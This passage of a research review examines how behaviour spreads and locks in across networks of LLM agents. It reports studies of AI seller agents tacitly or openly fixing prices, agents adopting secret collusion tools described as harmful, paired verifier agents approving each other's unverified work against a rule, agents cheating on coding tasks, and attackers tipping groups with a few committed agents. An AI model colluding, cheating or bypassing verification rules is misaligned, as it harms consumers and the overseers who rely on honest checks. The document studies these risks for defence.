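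This is an example of hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its past as well as its present conditions. De Marzo and colleagues demonstrated it by starting with 30 stubborn agents for one opinion, gradually replacing them with 30 for the other, and then reversing the process. The group switched at different points in the two directions. With no stubborn agents present, two groups with the same model, prompt and graph could hold opposite opinions, depending on which opinion stubborn agents had supported earlier. The agents had no memory of that earlier influence, which persisted only through the current opinions they kept showing one another.

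Across the models, the measured tipping points clustered around the predicted ones. For some opinion pairs, the stubborn agents needed to tip the group numbered less than 10% of the ordinary agents. An attacker may need even fewer if those agents post more often than everyone else, because an agent responds to the majority it sees rather than the actual majority.

Banerjee and Moghaddas found a similar effect when they asked agents that already believed a claim whether to maintain or abandon it. After permanent believers had brought a group to full adoption, the group stayed there even when the researchers removed those believers. The difference between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to sustain it was largest for the least plausible claims.

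### When group size makes the outcome predictable

Evidence on how group size affects conformity is mixed. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, used the same formula without the bias term and found that conformity usually weakened in large groups. They estimated that coordination became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. But in the 2026 experiments, conformity held steady or rose slightly in three newer models as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while bias tended to weaken. Stronger conformity and weaker bias would both make large groups easier to lock into an opinion. The results may differ because the newer models are better at reading long lists, but the two studies also used different opinions.

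Size can also matter because chance has less influence in a large group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds, and its prompt doesn't mention a wider group. To simulate thousands of agents with little compute, the researchers first measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history.

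Groups usually agreed on one word, and the larger the group, the more often the same word won. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. A few early choices could decide the result in small groups but averaged out in large ones, where a calculation that tracked only the share of agents with each history predicted the winner.

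The group size needed for this varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama 3.1 70B on "short" and "tall", while chance still affected groups of about 10,000 agents running a Qwen model on "Black" and "White". The winning word could also change with group size. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing one group size is therefore not enough, according to City St George's, the London university where Flint works.

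Chance matters less in a large group, but the group's past still matters. The agents in those games all started with empty memories. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) started large groups in full agreement on a word, then added committed agents that always used another. In groups running a DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population were enough to replace one word for an emotion with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Experiments with people have found a tipping point of 25%.

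An attacker can sometimes reduce the total number of committed agents needed by moving the group to a third word first. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word lowered the total over both steps. But a group that resists every direct attack an operator tests may still be vulnerable to an indirect one.

### The same agents on sparser networks

The naming games and the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues used fully connected groups, so their results cannot show how much topology matters. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the agents from the naming game on other networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the winning word changed with the topology. "Tall" won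 at least 99.5% of runs when any two agents could interact, while "short" won at least 94.5% when each agent had only four contacts.

Topology also affected whether some groups agreed at all. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement in groups of 1,000 or more when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each had four fixed contacts. When the researchers reshuffled the contacts before every interaction, the groups again failed to agree. Agreement therefore required lasting neighbours, probably because they let small areas of agreement form and grow.

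The position of committed agents had an even more consistent effect. On a network of 10,000 agents where a few had many more contacts than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn an established word was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. This order held for every model and word pair tested, apart from some ties.

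But the effect of making the network sparser depended on the model. The table shows the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn the word that a fully connected group prefers.

| Model | Everyone can meet | Four contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% |

The fully connected network was therefore the safer of the two for Phi-4 and the riskier for Llama.

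### From two opinions to working systems

Most deployed agents do tasks quite different from choosing between two opinions. In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, agents saw no evidence or arguments, could not abstain and had little or no opportunity to reason before answering. They had only a list of other agents' choices, so following the majority was a natural response. The closest parallels in real work are probably choices with no clearly right answer, such as which of two file formats a team should use.

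Agents can be much harder to sway when they can see the answer for themselves. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models answered simple perceptual questions after a unanimous majority had given the wrong answer. When the prompt did not name the experiment, conformity was close to zero in every model tested. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that models similarly resisted answers far from their own. They suggest that a series of small, plausible steps might overcome this resistance, but they did not test that.

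Groups can also lock into wrong answers to factual questions. In *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026), groups of small open models answered multiple-choice questions, then revised their answers after learning how many peers had chosen each option. On a test of common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus at least 71% of the time, compared with at most 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Increasing the group size from six agents to 24 made no difference.

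This gap probably overstates the influence of the starting majority, because groups start with a wrong majority mostly on hard questions, which their members would be more likely to get wrong anyway. De Marzo and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the starting opinions themselves. Hu's agents also received only a count of their peers' answers, without reasons or new evidence. A coding agent can run a test whose result doesn't depend on other agents' opinions, so a wrong majority may change its answer as soon as one agent runs the test and shares the result. If no agent can check, or the agents share the same misconception, the group is more likely to keep its starting opinion.

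## Collusion with and without a communication link

An agent can follow a majority without expecting anything in return. Collusion is harder to sustain because each member has a reason to leave. Suppose four sellers charge a high price. If three keep to it, the fourth can earn more by charging slightly less and taking their customers. In the opinion groups, each new supporter of a view tended to attract others, but here a seller can earn more by undercutting when more of its rivals hold the high price. A profit-seeking seller will hold the price only if it expects to lose more from its rivals' response to a cut than it would gain from the cut.

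### What makes a high price last

Let C be a seller's profit per period while everyone colludes, N its profit when everyone competes, and D its profit in a period when it undercuts the others. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period's profit relative to this one's. Suppose that after any undercut, all sellers charge the competitive price for good. Colluding forever is then worth C/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good when

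δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved this condition for two sellers who can each charge only the high price or the competitive one. The same reasoning applies to more sellers and other undercuts if everyone responds.

In the simulated market of Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each of four sellers pays 1 to make a unit. Each earns 0.201 per period if all charge the monopoly price, 2.05, and 0.082 if all charge the competitive price, 1.33. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. The required weight on future profit is therefore about 0.54. At a weight of 0.5, colluding forever is worth 0.40 and undercutting 0.42, so the seller undercuts. At 0.6, colluding is worth 0.50 and undercutting 0.46, so the seller keeps the monopoly price.

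The threat of retaliation works only if rivals notice the undercut. If they notice with probability ρ, the required weight rises to

(D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

| Price the four sellers aim for | Share of undercuts noticed | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | All | 0.54 |
| 2.05 | Half | 0.70 |
| 2.05 | One in ten | 0.92 |
| 2.05 | None | Collusion cannot last |
| 1.60 | All | 0.26 |

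In the last row, a seller undercuts a price of 1.60 by charging about 1.42, the most profitable undercut. A smaller price rise is easier to sustain because a seller gains less by undercutting it. The sellers exchange no messages in any row, so the message graph is the same throughout, and the results differ because of patience, payoffs and the ability to see deviations.

Sellers may still compete when the condition holds. Competing forever is also stable, because no seller gains by raising its price alone. So the same agents could end up at either price, much as the bistable groups could settle on either opinion.

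### Two sellers that never exchanged a message

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran an early test with GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. Two agents sold competing products for 300 periods. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, without any suggestion to cooperate or retaliate. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, but did not know how demand worked or that its rival was a program.

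The agents reached prices above the competitive level under both prompts tested, with 21 runs of each. One prompt included a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability. The other included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. The first led to higher prices, and to profits close to those of a monopolist controlling both firms. This small difference in wording changed the outcome, although each agent could see the same information under both prompts. Fish and colleagues later found that the main results also held with GPT-5.2.

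The researchers also looked for signs that the prospect of retaliation affected the agents' prices. They reset runs to an early period and replaced one agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent then set substantially higher prices. In the original runs, agents tended to answer a rival's low price with low prices for several periods, though the response faded over time. Both findings fit the repeated-game account, in which a seller avoids cutting its price because it expects rivals to cut theirs in response.

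A graph of messages between these agents would show two isolated nodes, but the market linked them. Each agent's prompt included the other's past prices, so the market worked like the shared files and memories that connected agents in other experiments. Hiding the prices would weaken this link but not remove it, because each seller's sales depend on every seller's price. In Lee's market, one seller's cut from 2.05 to 1.50 reduces each rival's sales by about 60%. A seller that saw only its own sales would notice the drop, although in a real market it might mistake it for a fall in demand.

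### Patience, price data and more rivals

Keppo and colleagues tested the condition more directly by varying the agents' patience and their access to price data. The prompt set a patient agent's weight on the future to 0.95 and a short-sighted agent's to 0. Most experiments used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 10 runs per condition, and they repeated some with GPT-5-mini in 5 runs each. The table shows how far prices ended above or below the competitive price for two sellers.

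| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both short-sighted | About 0% | −29% |
| Both patient, only one sees the other's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both patient, told to avoid collusion | Not tested | −29% |

The differences go in the predicted directions, but the agents did not follow the condition exactly. In the simple model, one short-sighted seller is enough to rule out collusion, yet prices stayed well above the competitive level with both DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini. Hiding prices from one seller lowered the price by 15 percentage points for both, which removed about two thirds of the increase for DeepSeek but only about a quarter for GPT-5-mini. The value of cutting this link therefore depended on the language model.

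Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of DeepSeek sellers and concluded that this breaks up collusion. Three sellers settled on an average price of 2.00, higher than the 1.80 charged by two. Four sellers settled on 1.63 but took more than twice as long as two, and five did not settle within 1,000 periods. They reported prices 11% above the competitive price with four sellers and 3% above it with five.

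Those two percentages understate how high the prices were, because they use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, as the benchmark, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee gives 1.33 for four sellers under the same demand formula, which puts their price about 23% above the competitive level, almost the same as for two sellers. For five sellers, the formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31, and the lowest final price averaged 15% above that. Four sellers covered less of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price, about 42% compared with 73% for two. Extra sellers therefore made collusion weaker and less stable but did not restore competitive prices.

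Field evidence also suggests that one colluder is not enough to raise margins. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The stations competed in the same place before and after adoption, so the change came from how they set prices.

### Four models in the same market

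Lee's own experiment held the market fixed and changed which models ran the four sellers. It used inexpensive models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each combination ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The measure of collusion is the sellers' profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level.

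| Models running the four sellers | Share of possible gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

All seven markets had the same rules, the same visible prices and no messages, yet profits ranged from near-monopoly to below competitive levels. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion, since the Gemini and Claude mixture earned more than either model alone.

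A high price is poor evidence of collusion. The GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they had all posted in the first period. The agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement, but they earned less than half the competitive profit.

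Retaliation was also weaker than the repeated-game account suggests. After the first 30 periods, Claude sellers followed only 18% of new undercuts with a price cut in the next period, and Gemini sellers followed 22%. A seller could often have undercut them without an immediate response. In mixed markets, sellers that charged a few cents less than Gemini earned more than Gemini. These high prices may have lasted partly because the agents stopped trying other prices, rather than because retaliation deterred them. An operator who used the condition to forecast collusion could miss cases like this, where agents hold a price that a profit-maximizing seller would undercut.

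Developers who tune agents for profit may strengthen collusion. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents colluded more stably after software had revised their prompts to increase profit. The revised prompts also sustained collusion in new markets with different demand.

### When sellers can talk

A message channel lets agents agree on things that prices alone leave unclear, such as whose turn it is to win a sale. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, sellers in a simulated auction had an optional chat. Every model tested used it to agree on minimum prices, without any instruction to do so, and some agents arranged to take turns at profitable trades. Another language model rated the game logs for illegal conduct, and the share of games rated at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Both models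 had the same channel, so its presence alone would not have predicted how often the sellers colluded.

*Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing agents on cooperative tasks, found that most models tended to collude when given a private channel. But agents often discussed a collusive plan without carrying it out, so counting suspicious messages would overstate the harm.

Agents sometimes choose whether a communication link exists. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret tools for colluding in a game of deception and a game about managing a shared resource. The agents adopted the tools when they gave an advantage, even though the tools were described as unfair and harmful to others. A graph drawn before the game would have omitted the links these tools created.

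### A channel too narrow for the rule

More communication can also end collusion. The evidence comes from a task that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that they found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. It began either with an explicit agreement or with one agent privately relaxing the rule.

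In Cahyono's version, two agents repeatedly check pieces of code and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. The logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, but each message can hold only 200, so no agent can accept without breaking the rule. Agents earn a reward when their verdict matches whether the work was done properly, which usually favours accepting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept anyway.

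Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs that had started colluding under a reward, then tried different ways to stop the collusion.

| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stop, record of past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
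| Rewards stop, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stop, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. Replacing one agent stopped joint acceptance because the newcomer followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When the reward continued, collusion often returned. It formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one experienced colluder, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents.

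Cahyono then removed the message limit, so the agents could send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty. The former colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The agents went back to checking properly even though the links between them were the same and had more capacity.

This case resembles price fixing only loosely. By Cahyono's account, the reward depended on whether a verdict was right, so neither agent had to fear retaliation for rejecting the other's work. Cahyono considers the initial rule-breaking a reasonable response to a rule nobody could follow, and treats the continued rule-breaking as the problem. Even so, an operator who restricted the agents' messages after seeing them approve each other's unverified work would have made honest approval harder.

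### Thresholds in size, density and bandwidth

Jenkins takes almost the opposite view of communication in *Critical Mass*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. Jenkins uses percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join up to connect a large part of a network, to derive thresholds in the number of agents, network density and link bandwidth. Beyond these thresholds, coordinated malicious activity sustains itself. Jenkins reports a similarly sharp transition for collusion and supports it with simulations of mixed populations of agents. A separate model uses a reproduction number to describe how compromised behaviour spreads through networks of trust.

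On a large random graph, the standard percolation condition is the same as the growth condition for simple contagion. Under this condition, the number of agents, link density and bandwidth can trade off. If every link works, 1,001 agents need a density of just over 0.1% to meet it, and 101 agents need just over 1%. If bandwidth is so low that only half the links work, the required density doubles.

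Such a derivation proves a result about a model, and simulations can check that result. Applying it to real agents requires a further assumption about behaviour. Percolation theory treats two agents as joined whenever a working path connects them, so using it to forecast collusion means assuming that agents who can coordinate will do so. The basic percolation condition does not include payoffs, patience or the expected response to a defector.

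The experiments include exceptions for all three quantities. The GPT-4 sellers colluded with a message density of zero. Collusion was weaker with five sellers than with two in the tests by Keppo and colleagues, and greater bandwidth ended collusion among Cahyono's agents. A threshold could still hold for large conspiracies that depend on messages. A hundred agents planning a joint attack could hardly agree on targets and timing by watching prices, so they would need a connected network. But a network below the threshold could contain small groups that collude, or larger ones that coordinate through a shared environment.

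### When cutting links would reduce collusion

Removing a message channel is most likely to help when agents have to agree on something they cannot infer from their surroundings. The auction sellers who took turns needed to know who would sit out each round, which would have been awkward to arrange through prices. Removing the chat before agents make such a deal would probably prevent many of these schemes. Removing it afterwards may do less, because agents can remember the arrangement. In Cahyono's experiment, even deleting the record of past conversations had no effect on the DeepSeek pairs.

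Restricting price data can help when sellers hold their prices because they expect rivals to notice a cut. Keppo and colleagues connect their results to the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which targeted the use of competitors' non-public information in pricing software. A shared data supplier links all the sellers that use it, even if they never contact one another, so cutting that link could lower prices where banning messages between sellers would not. The benefit would be smaller where prices are public or sellers can detect an undercut from their own sales.

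Cutting links does little if the agents would choose the same price anyway. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before any of them had seen another's price. Copies of one model can start from a common price because they share the same training, which no change to the network can undo. They still need to keep the price high afterwards, but they don't need to communicate to settle on a starting price.

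In such cases, an operator may have to change the agents' incentives or instructions. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion brought its prices down almost to cost. That result may not carry over to other settings. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied firms run by language models that chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Lee reports that external enforcement reduced collusion in that setting, but a ban written only in the prompt did not.

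## Forecasting a cascade before deployment

Results from one group of agents often fail to carry over to another, so an operator who wants a forecast has to measure the agents that will actually run. This is easier than it would be with people, because an operator can put the same prompt to a language model hundreds of times. A forecast can combine such measurements with the graph in five steps:

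1. Measure the response curve, using the prompt, tools and task that the agents will have in deployment. Include agents that have seen no adopters, since some fail without any contact.
2. Record what each agent reads during a trial run, including shared files and its own memory.
3. Simulate many runs on the real graph, drawing each agent's decisions from the measured curve.
4. Run real agents on a graph that played no part in the fitting, and compare the results with the forecast.
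5. Report the possible outcomes with their probabilities, such as the chance that more than half the agents adopt, instead of a single average.

One of Vaid's experiments shows why the second step must cover an agent's past. Agents worked on a new programming problem with an empty shared record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been empty. A log of the new task alone would show no exposure in either group. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the cheating rate was 39%.

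### Curves that depend on the number of contacts

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini carried out most of this procedure on networks of 1,000 agents, all running a small Mistral model. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post. It then decided whether to share the post, and decided again whenever that number rose. Baumann and Starnini also gave the same prompts to single agents, 200 times for each combination of degree and number of sharing contacts.

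Simulations using these measured probabilities closely matched the behavior of the full populations, including the share of starters needed to set off a large cascade. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than forecast. Baumann and Starnini expected a good match, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. Agents that exchange arguments or check facts would be a harder test.

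These agents had no fixed threshold for sharing a post, whether measured by the number or the proportion of contacts who had shared it, and this undermines the forecast. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while one that saw 20 of 100 did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The simulations by Banerjee and Moghaddas would have been wrong about agents like these because they convert every neighbourhood into a count out of ten, which treats the two cases as the same.

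Averaging the curves over all the degrees in a network also failed. On networks where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the forecast final share was wrong by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post. Every degree had equal weight, so the 11% of agents with at least ten contacts accounted for 94% of the average. The forecast could be too high or too low. For a post about gun rights on the sparsest network, the averaged curve failed to predict a cascade that reached about 73% of the agents. If all agents have the same degree, one curve from agents with that degree is enough.

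A forecast must also allow for repeated decisions. Let f(m) be the chance that an agent adopts when it sees m adopters. If it decides once at each number up to m, the chance that it has adopted by then is

F(m) = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m)).

If an agent's chances of adopting are 10%, 20% and 40% at one, two and three adopters, its cumulative chance of adopting is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 57%. An operator who used only the 40% figure would underestimate the spread.

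Measuring a small team takes few queries. In the original eight-agent example, each agent has three or four contacts, so there are seven possible combinations of contact count and adopter count with at least one adopter. At 200 queries per combination, measuring them all takes 1,400 queries. Measuring every combination up to 155 contacts, the highest degree in Baumann and Starnini's networks, would take about 2.4 million queries.

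### When the riskier network depends on the rule

An operator who has a response curve can work out which of two networks is riskier at the start. Suppose two linked agents start with a false claim and every agent has four contacts. On the ring of 20, with the starters side by side, two other agents read both starters and two more read only one. In a network where the starters share no contacts, six other agents read one starter each.

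Under rule A, an agent adopts with probability 0.30 after one exposure and 0.51 after two, as in a simple contagion. Under rule B, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.90. On the ring, the expected number of new adopters in the first step is 2 × 0.51 + 2 × 0.30 = 1.62 under rule A and 2 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.90 under rule B. In the other network, it is 6 × 0.30 = 1.80 under rule A and 6 × 0.05 = 0.30 under rule B.

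| Rule | Expected adopters, ring | Expected adopters, no shared contacts | Chance of no adopters, ring | Chance of no adopters, no shared contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.30, then 0.51) | 1.62 | 1.80 | 12% | 12% |
| B (0.05, then 0.90) | 1.90 | 0.30 | 1% | 74% |

The ring is slightly safer under rule A and much riskier under rule B. An average doesn't show that, under rule A, the two networks have the same chance of producing no new adopters, because in both networks all six links from the starters must fail to transmit.

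If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of adoption after one and two exposures, the ring produces more first-step adopters when 2p₁ + 2p₂ > 6p₁, or when p₂ is more than twice p₁. Later steps depend on how the new adopters' contacts overlap, so this comparison cannot replace a simulation.

### Opposite results on clustered networks

Experiments with language models have given conflicting results on how clustering affects spread. In the belief study by Banerjee and Moghaddas, the weather claim spread further on clustered networks (67% against 43%), while in Vaid's networks, cheating spread further on random ones (34% against 26%).

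Different response curves could explain this. Banerjee and Moghaddas say their agents needed reinforcement, whereas most agents in one of Vaid's team experiments cheated after a single unlabelled cheat. Since the probability of cheating was already above one half, a second cheat could not double it. By the calculation above, such a cheat should therefore spread better at first where contacts do not overlap.

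However, the cheating result is too weak to confirm this explanation, because each figure probably comes from only two networks, while the belief study had 100 runs per network. Agents in one network influence one another, so a network of 256 agents does not provide 256 independent observations. If the final share had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across networks of the same shape, an experimenter would need about 17 networks of each shape for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point gap.

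*Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a smaller test in which seven agents adopted on a random network and four on a clustered one. Half of the notified agents adopted in each case. The totals differed because notifications reached 14 agents on the random network and only eight on the clustered one, where the four agents linking the first adopters to everyone else all declined. One run on each network is too few to show which favours spread, but the test illustrates why an operator should record exposure. An operator who saw only the totals might conclude that the agents on the random network were easier to persuade.

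### Forecasts from pairwise influence

Measuring every response curve in a large network takes a lot of work. One shortcut is to measure only how strongly each agent influences each other agent. Liu (2026) tried this in *Contagion Networks* with three copies of a DeepSeek model. Each agent had a weight for each of five ways of reasoning, such as working step by step or relying on evidence. One agent judged pairs of answers from another, and after each judgement software raised the answering agent's weight for the winning method by 8% and lowered its weight for the losing method by 4%. Liu measured the judge's influence as the relative change in the answering agent's weights after 20 rounds.

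Liu put these influences in a matrix, with a 1 for each agent's influence on itself, and used its largest eigenvalue as the forecast. A value above 1 was supposed to mean that a fully connected group would converge on a few ways of reasoning, and the average was 1.39. For a chain, Liu instead multiplied the influences along successive links, which left about 1% after three links. Liu concluded that the same agents suppress the spread in a chain and amplify it when fully connected.

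The evidence for this is poor. If each of three agents has influence g on each of the others, the eigenvalue is 1 + 2g, so even an influence of 0.01 is enough to predict a cascade. Liu concedes that the threshold is "nearly tautological" and recommends removing the 1s from the matrix's diagonal in future work. That would lower the average eigenvalue to 0.39, well below the usual epidemic threshold of 1. The test of the fully connected group ran only once, and a measure of the variety in its reasoning fell by less than 2%.

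Liu also replaced the judges with coin tosses. The measured influence averaged 0.169 with coin tosses and 0.149 with judges from three different model families, so much of it may be random drift in the weights. Neither this difference nor that in a second comparison, 0.134 against 0.202, was statistically significant. The coin tosses produced an eigenvalue of about 1.19, which would predict a cascade even though there were no preferences to pass on.

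*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) lists the claim that the eigenvalue predicts influence as unverified, because connected agents showed no measurable amplification over isolated ones. Liu's audit divides each result by a baseline from isolated agents, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. In one simulation, agents that handled images appeared to amplify one another's biases, with an average ratio of 1.40. Liu then switched off a module that shifted the outputs of image agents only, and the ratio fell to 0.87. With the module on, even image agents that never communicated had ratios of about 1.5. Liu notes that calibrating the simulator on a few conditions could have missed this fault in the others.

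Real models with identical personas had ratios close to 1 when they exchanged only text. A real model that received pictures had a ratio of 1.72, but it was compared with isolated agents that received text, so the pictures alone could explain the increase. A fair baseline for a cascade forecast would keep the model, prompt and task the same and remove only the links between agents.

### What the order of adoption reveals

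After a test or an incident, an operator may know the order in which agents adopted. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues, 2023) showed that this order can help identify the adoption rule. Under a simple contagion, well-connected agents tend to adopt early because they have more chances of exposure. If agents adopt once a fixed share of their contacts has adopted, well-connected agents may adopt late because they need more of their contacts to adopt first.

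Cencetti and colleagues simulated several kinds of contagion on real contact networks, including ones from a workplace, schools and a hospital. On the workplace network, they used the correlation between agents' degree and their order of infection to distinguish threshold contagions from the others, with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To recognise contagions that spread through groups of three or more, they also compared each agent's number of three-member groups with its degree.

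A classifier that combined several such correlations correctly identified the type of contagion 84% of the time across nine networks. On the workplace network, its accuracy stayed above 70% even with data on only a random fifth of the members. It did worse with data on only the first adopters, which is all an operator would have while a cascade is still small. It also could not classify contagions on a network very different from the one it was trained on. The method is therefore more useful for investigating a cascade than for early warning.

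The overall pattern of spread is weaker evidence of the rule. Pond, Magsarjav and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Contagion Features without Social Reinforcement*, simulated people who write posts partly by copying passages from a randomly chosen contact. Less information flowed between contacts in denser networks, and long ties were weak channels. Researchers associate both features with complex contagion, but the simulated writers needed no reinforcement. They copied from somebody in half of their posts, so a writer with five contacts copied each of them in 10% of posts, while one with 20 contacts copied each in 2.5%. Divided attention may therefore produce the same pattern as a threshold.

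### Failing together without transmission

Agents that share a model or a prompt can fail for the same reason without influencing one another. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence in the instructions led many agents to cheat before any of them had seen cheating. Methods that infer an adoption rule assume instead that the behavior spread from one agent to another.

Failures with a shared cause can look like contagion on a graph. Suppose a faulty instruction gives each of 100 agents an independent 30% chance of failing, and each agent has six contacts. About 30 agents fail, and each has an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of having at least one failing contact. Agents that did not fail have the same 88% chance, so comparing the two groups would show no sign of contagion. But if the fault affects only one team's task, and members of that team mostly talk to one another, failures will cluster among linked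 agents and even this comparison will suggest contagion.

An operator can test whether failures spread through the links by running the same agents on the same task with the links cut. Any failures that remain cannot have come through those links. The operator can also plant the error in randomly chosen agents and check whether later failures begin near them in the network. When identical agents all react to the same input at once, there may be no early adopters to warn the operator.

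A common cause also affects the forecast when contagion is real, because it can trigger many agents at once and push a network past a tipping point that a single triggered agent would rarely reach.

### Power grids and banks

Engineers tried to forecast cascades from graphs long before language model agents existed. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared graph measures with a model of how electricity flows. They removed up to ten nodes from each of 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America, either at random or by one of four targeting methods. One graph measure was connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach.

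The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size in the flow model was 0.48, so connectivity loss accounted for only about 23% of the variation. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. The graph measures correctly showed that attacks on important nodes do more damage than random failures, but which nodes counted as important depended on the method. They were the nodes on many shortest routes under average path length, the nodes with the most links under connectivity loss, and the nodes carrying the most power in the flow model.

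The graph measures do not capture how load moves. When a node fails, the power it carried takes new routes set by physical laws, and may overload a distant line without overloading the node's neighbours. The study compares the graph measures with a simplified flow model, not with real blackouts.

In lending between banks, which network is safer can also depend on the size of the initial shock. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that dense links make a banking system more stable when shocks are small but spread the damage when shocks are large. In a 2013 piece of the same title for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Acemoglu explains that a ring of banks, unlike a complete network, is the most fragile arrangement when shocks are small.

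In a simple example, ten banks are either all linked or split into two separate groups of five. Each bank can absorb a loss of 2 from another bank's failure. One bank fails and spreads its losses equally across the banks linked to it.

| Loss passed on | Failed banks, all linked | Failed banks, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 |

When nine linked banks share a loss of 12, each loses 1.33 and survives, while four banks would lose 3 each and fail. When the loss is 20, all nine lose 2.22 each and fail, while separate groups would protect half the system. Similarly, the all-to-all network in NetSafe was among the safest designs against one liar but nearly the worst against two. An operator should therefore simulate cascades that start from different numbers of agents, including the number that a common fault could produce.

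In *Sharp Transitions and Systemic Risk in Sparse Financial Networks*, Bendel (2026) explains that extra links between banks need not increase the risk, because each bank then divides its exposure among more partners, much as an agent with a fixed message budget divides its messages among more contacts. Standard proofs of sharp thresholds therefore do not directly apply, since they require that adding a link never makes a cascade less likely.

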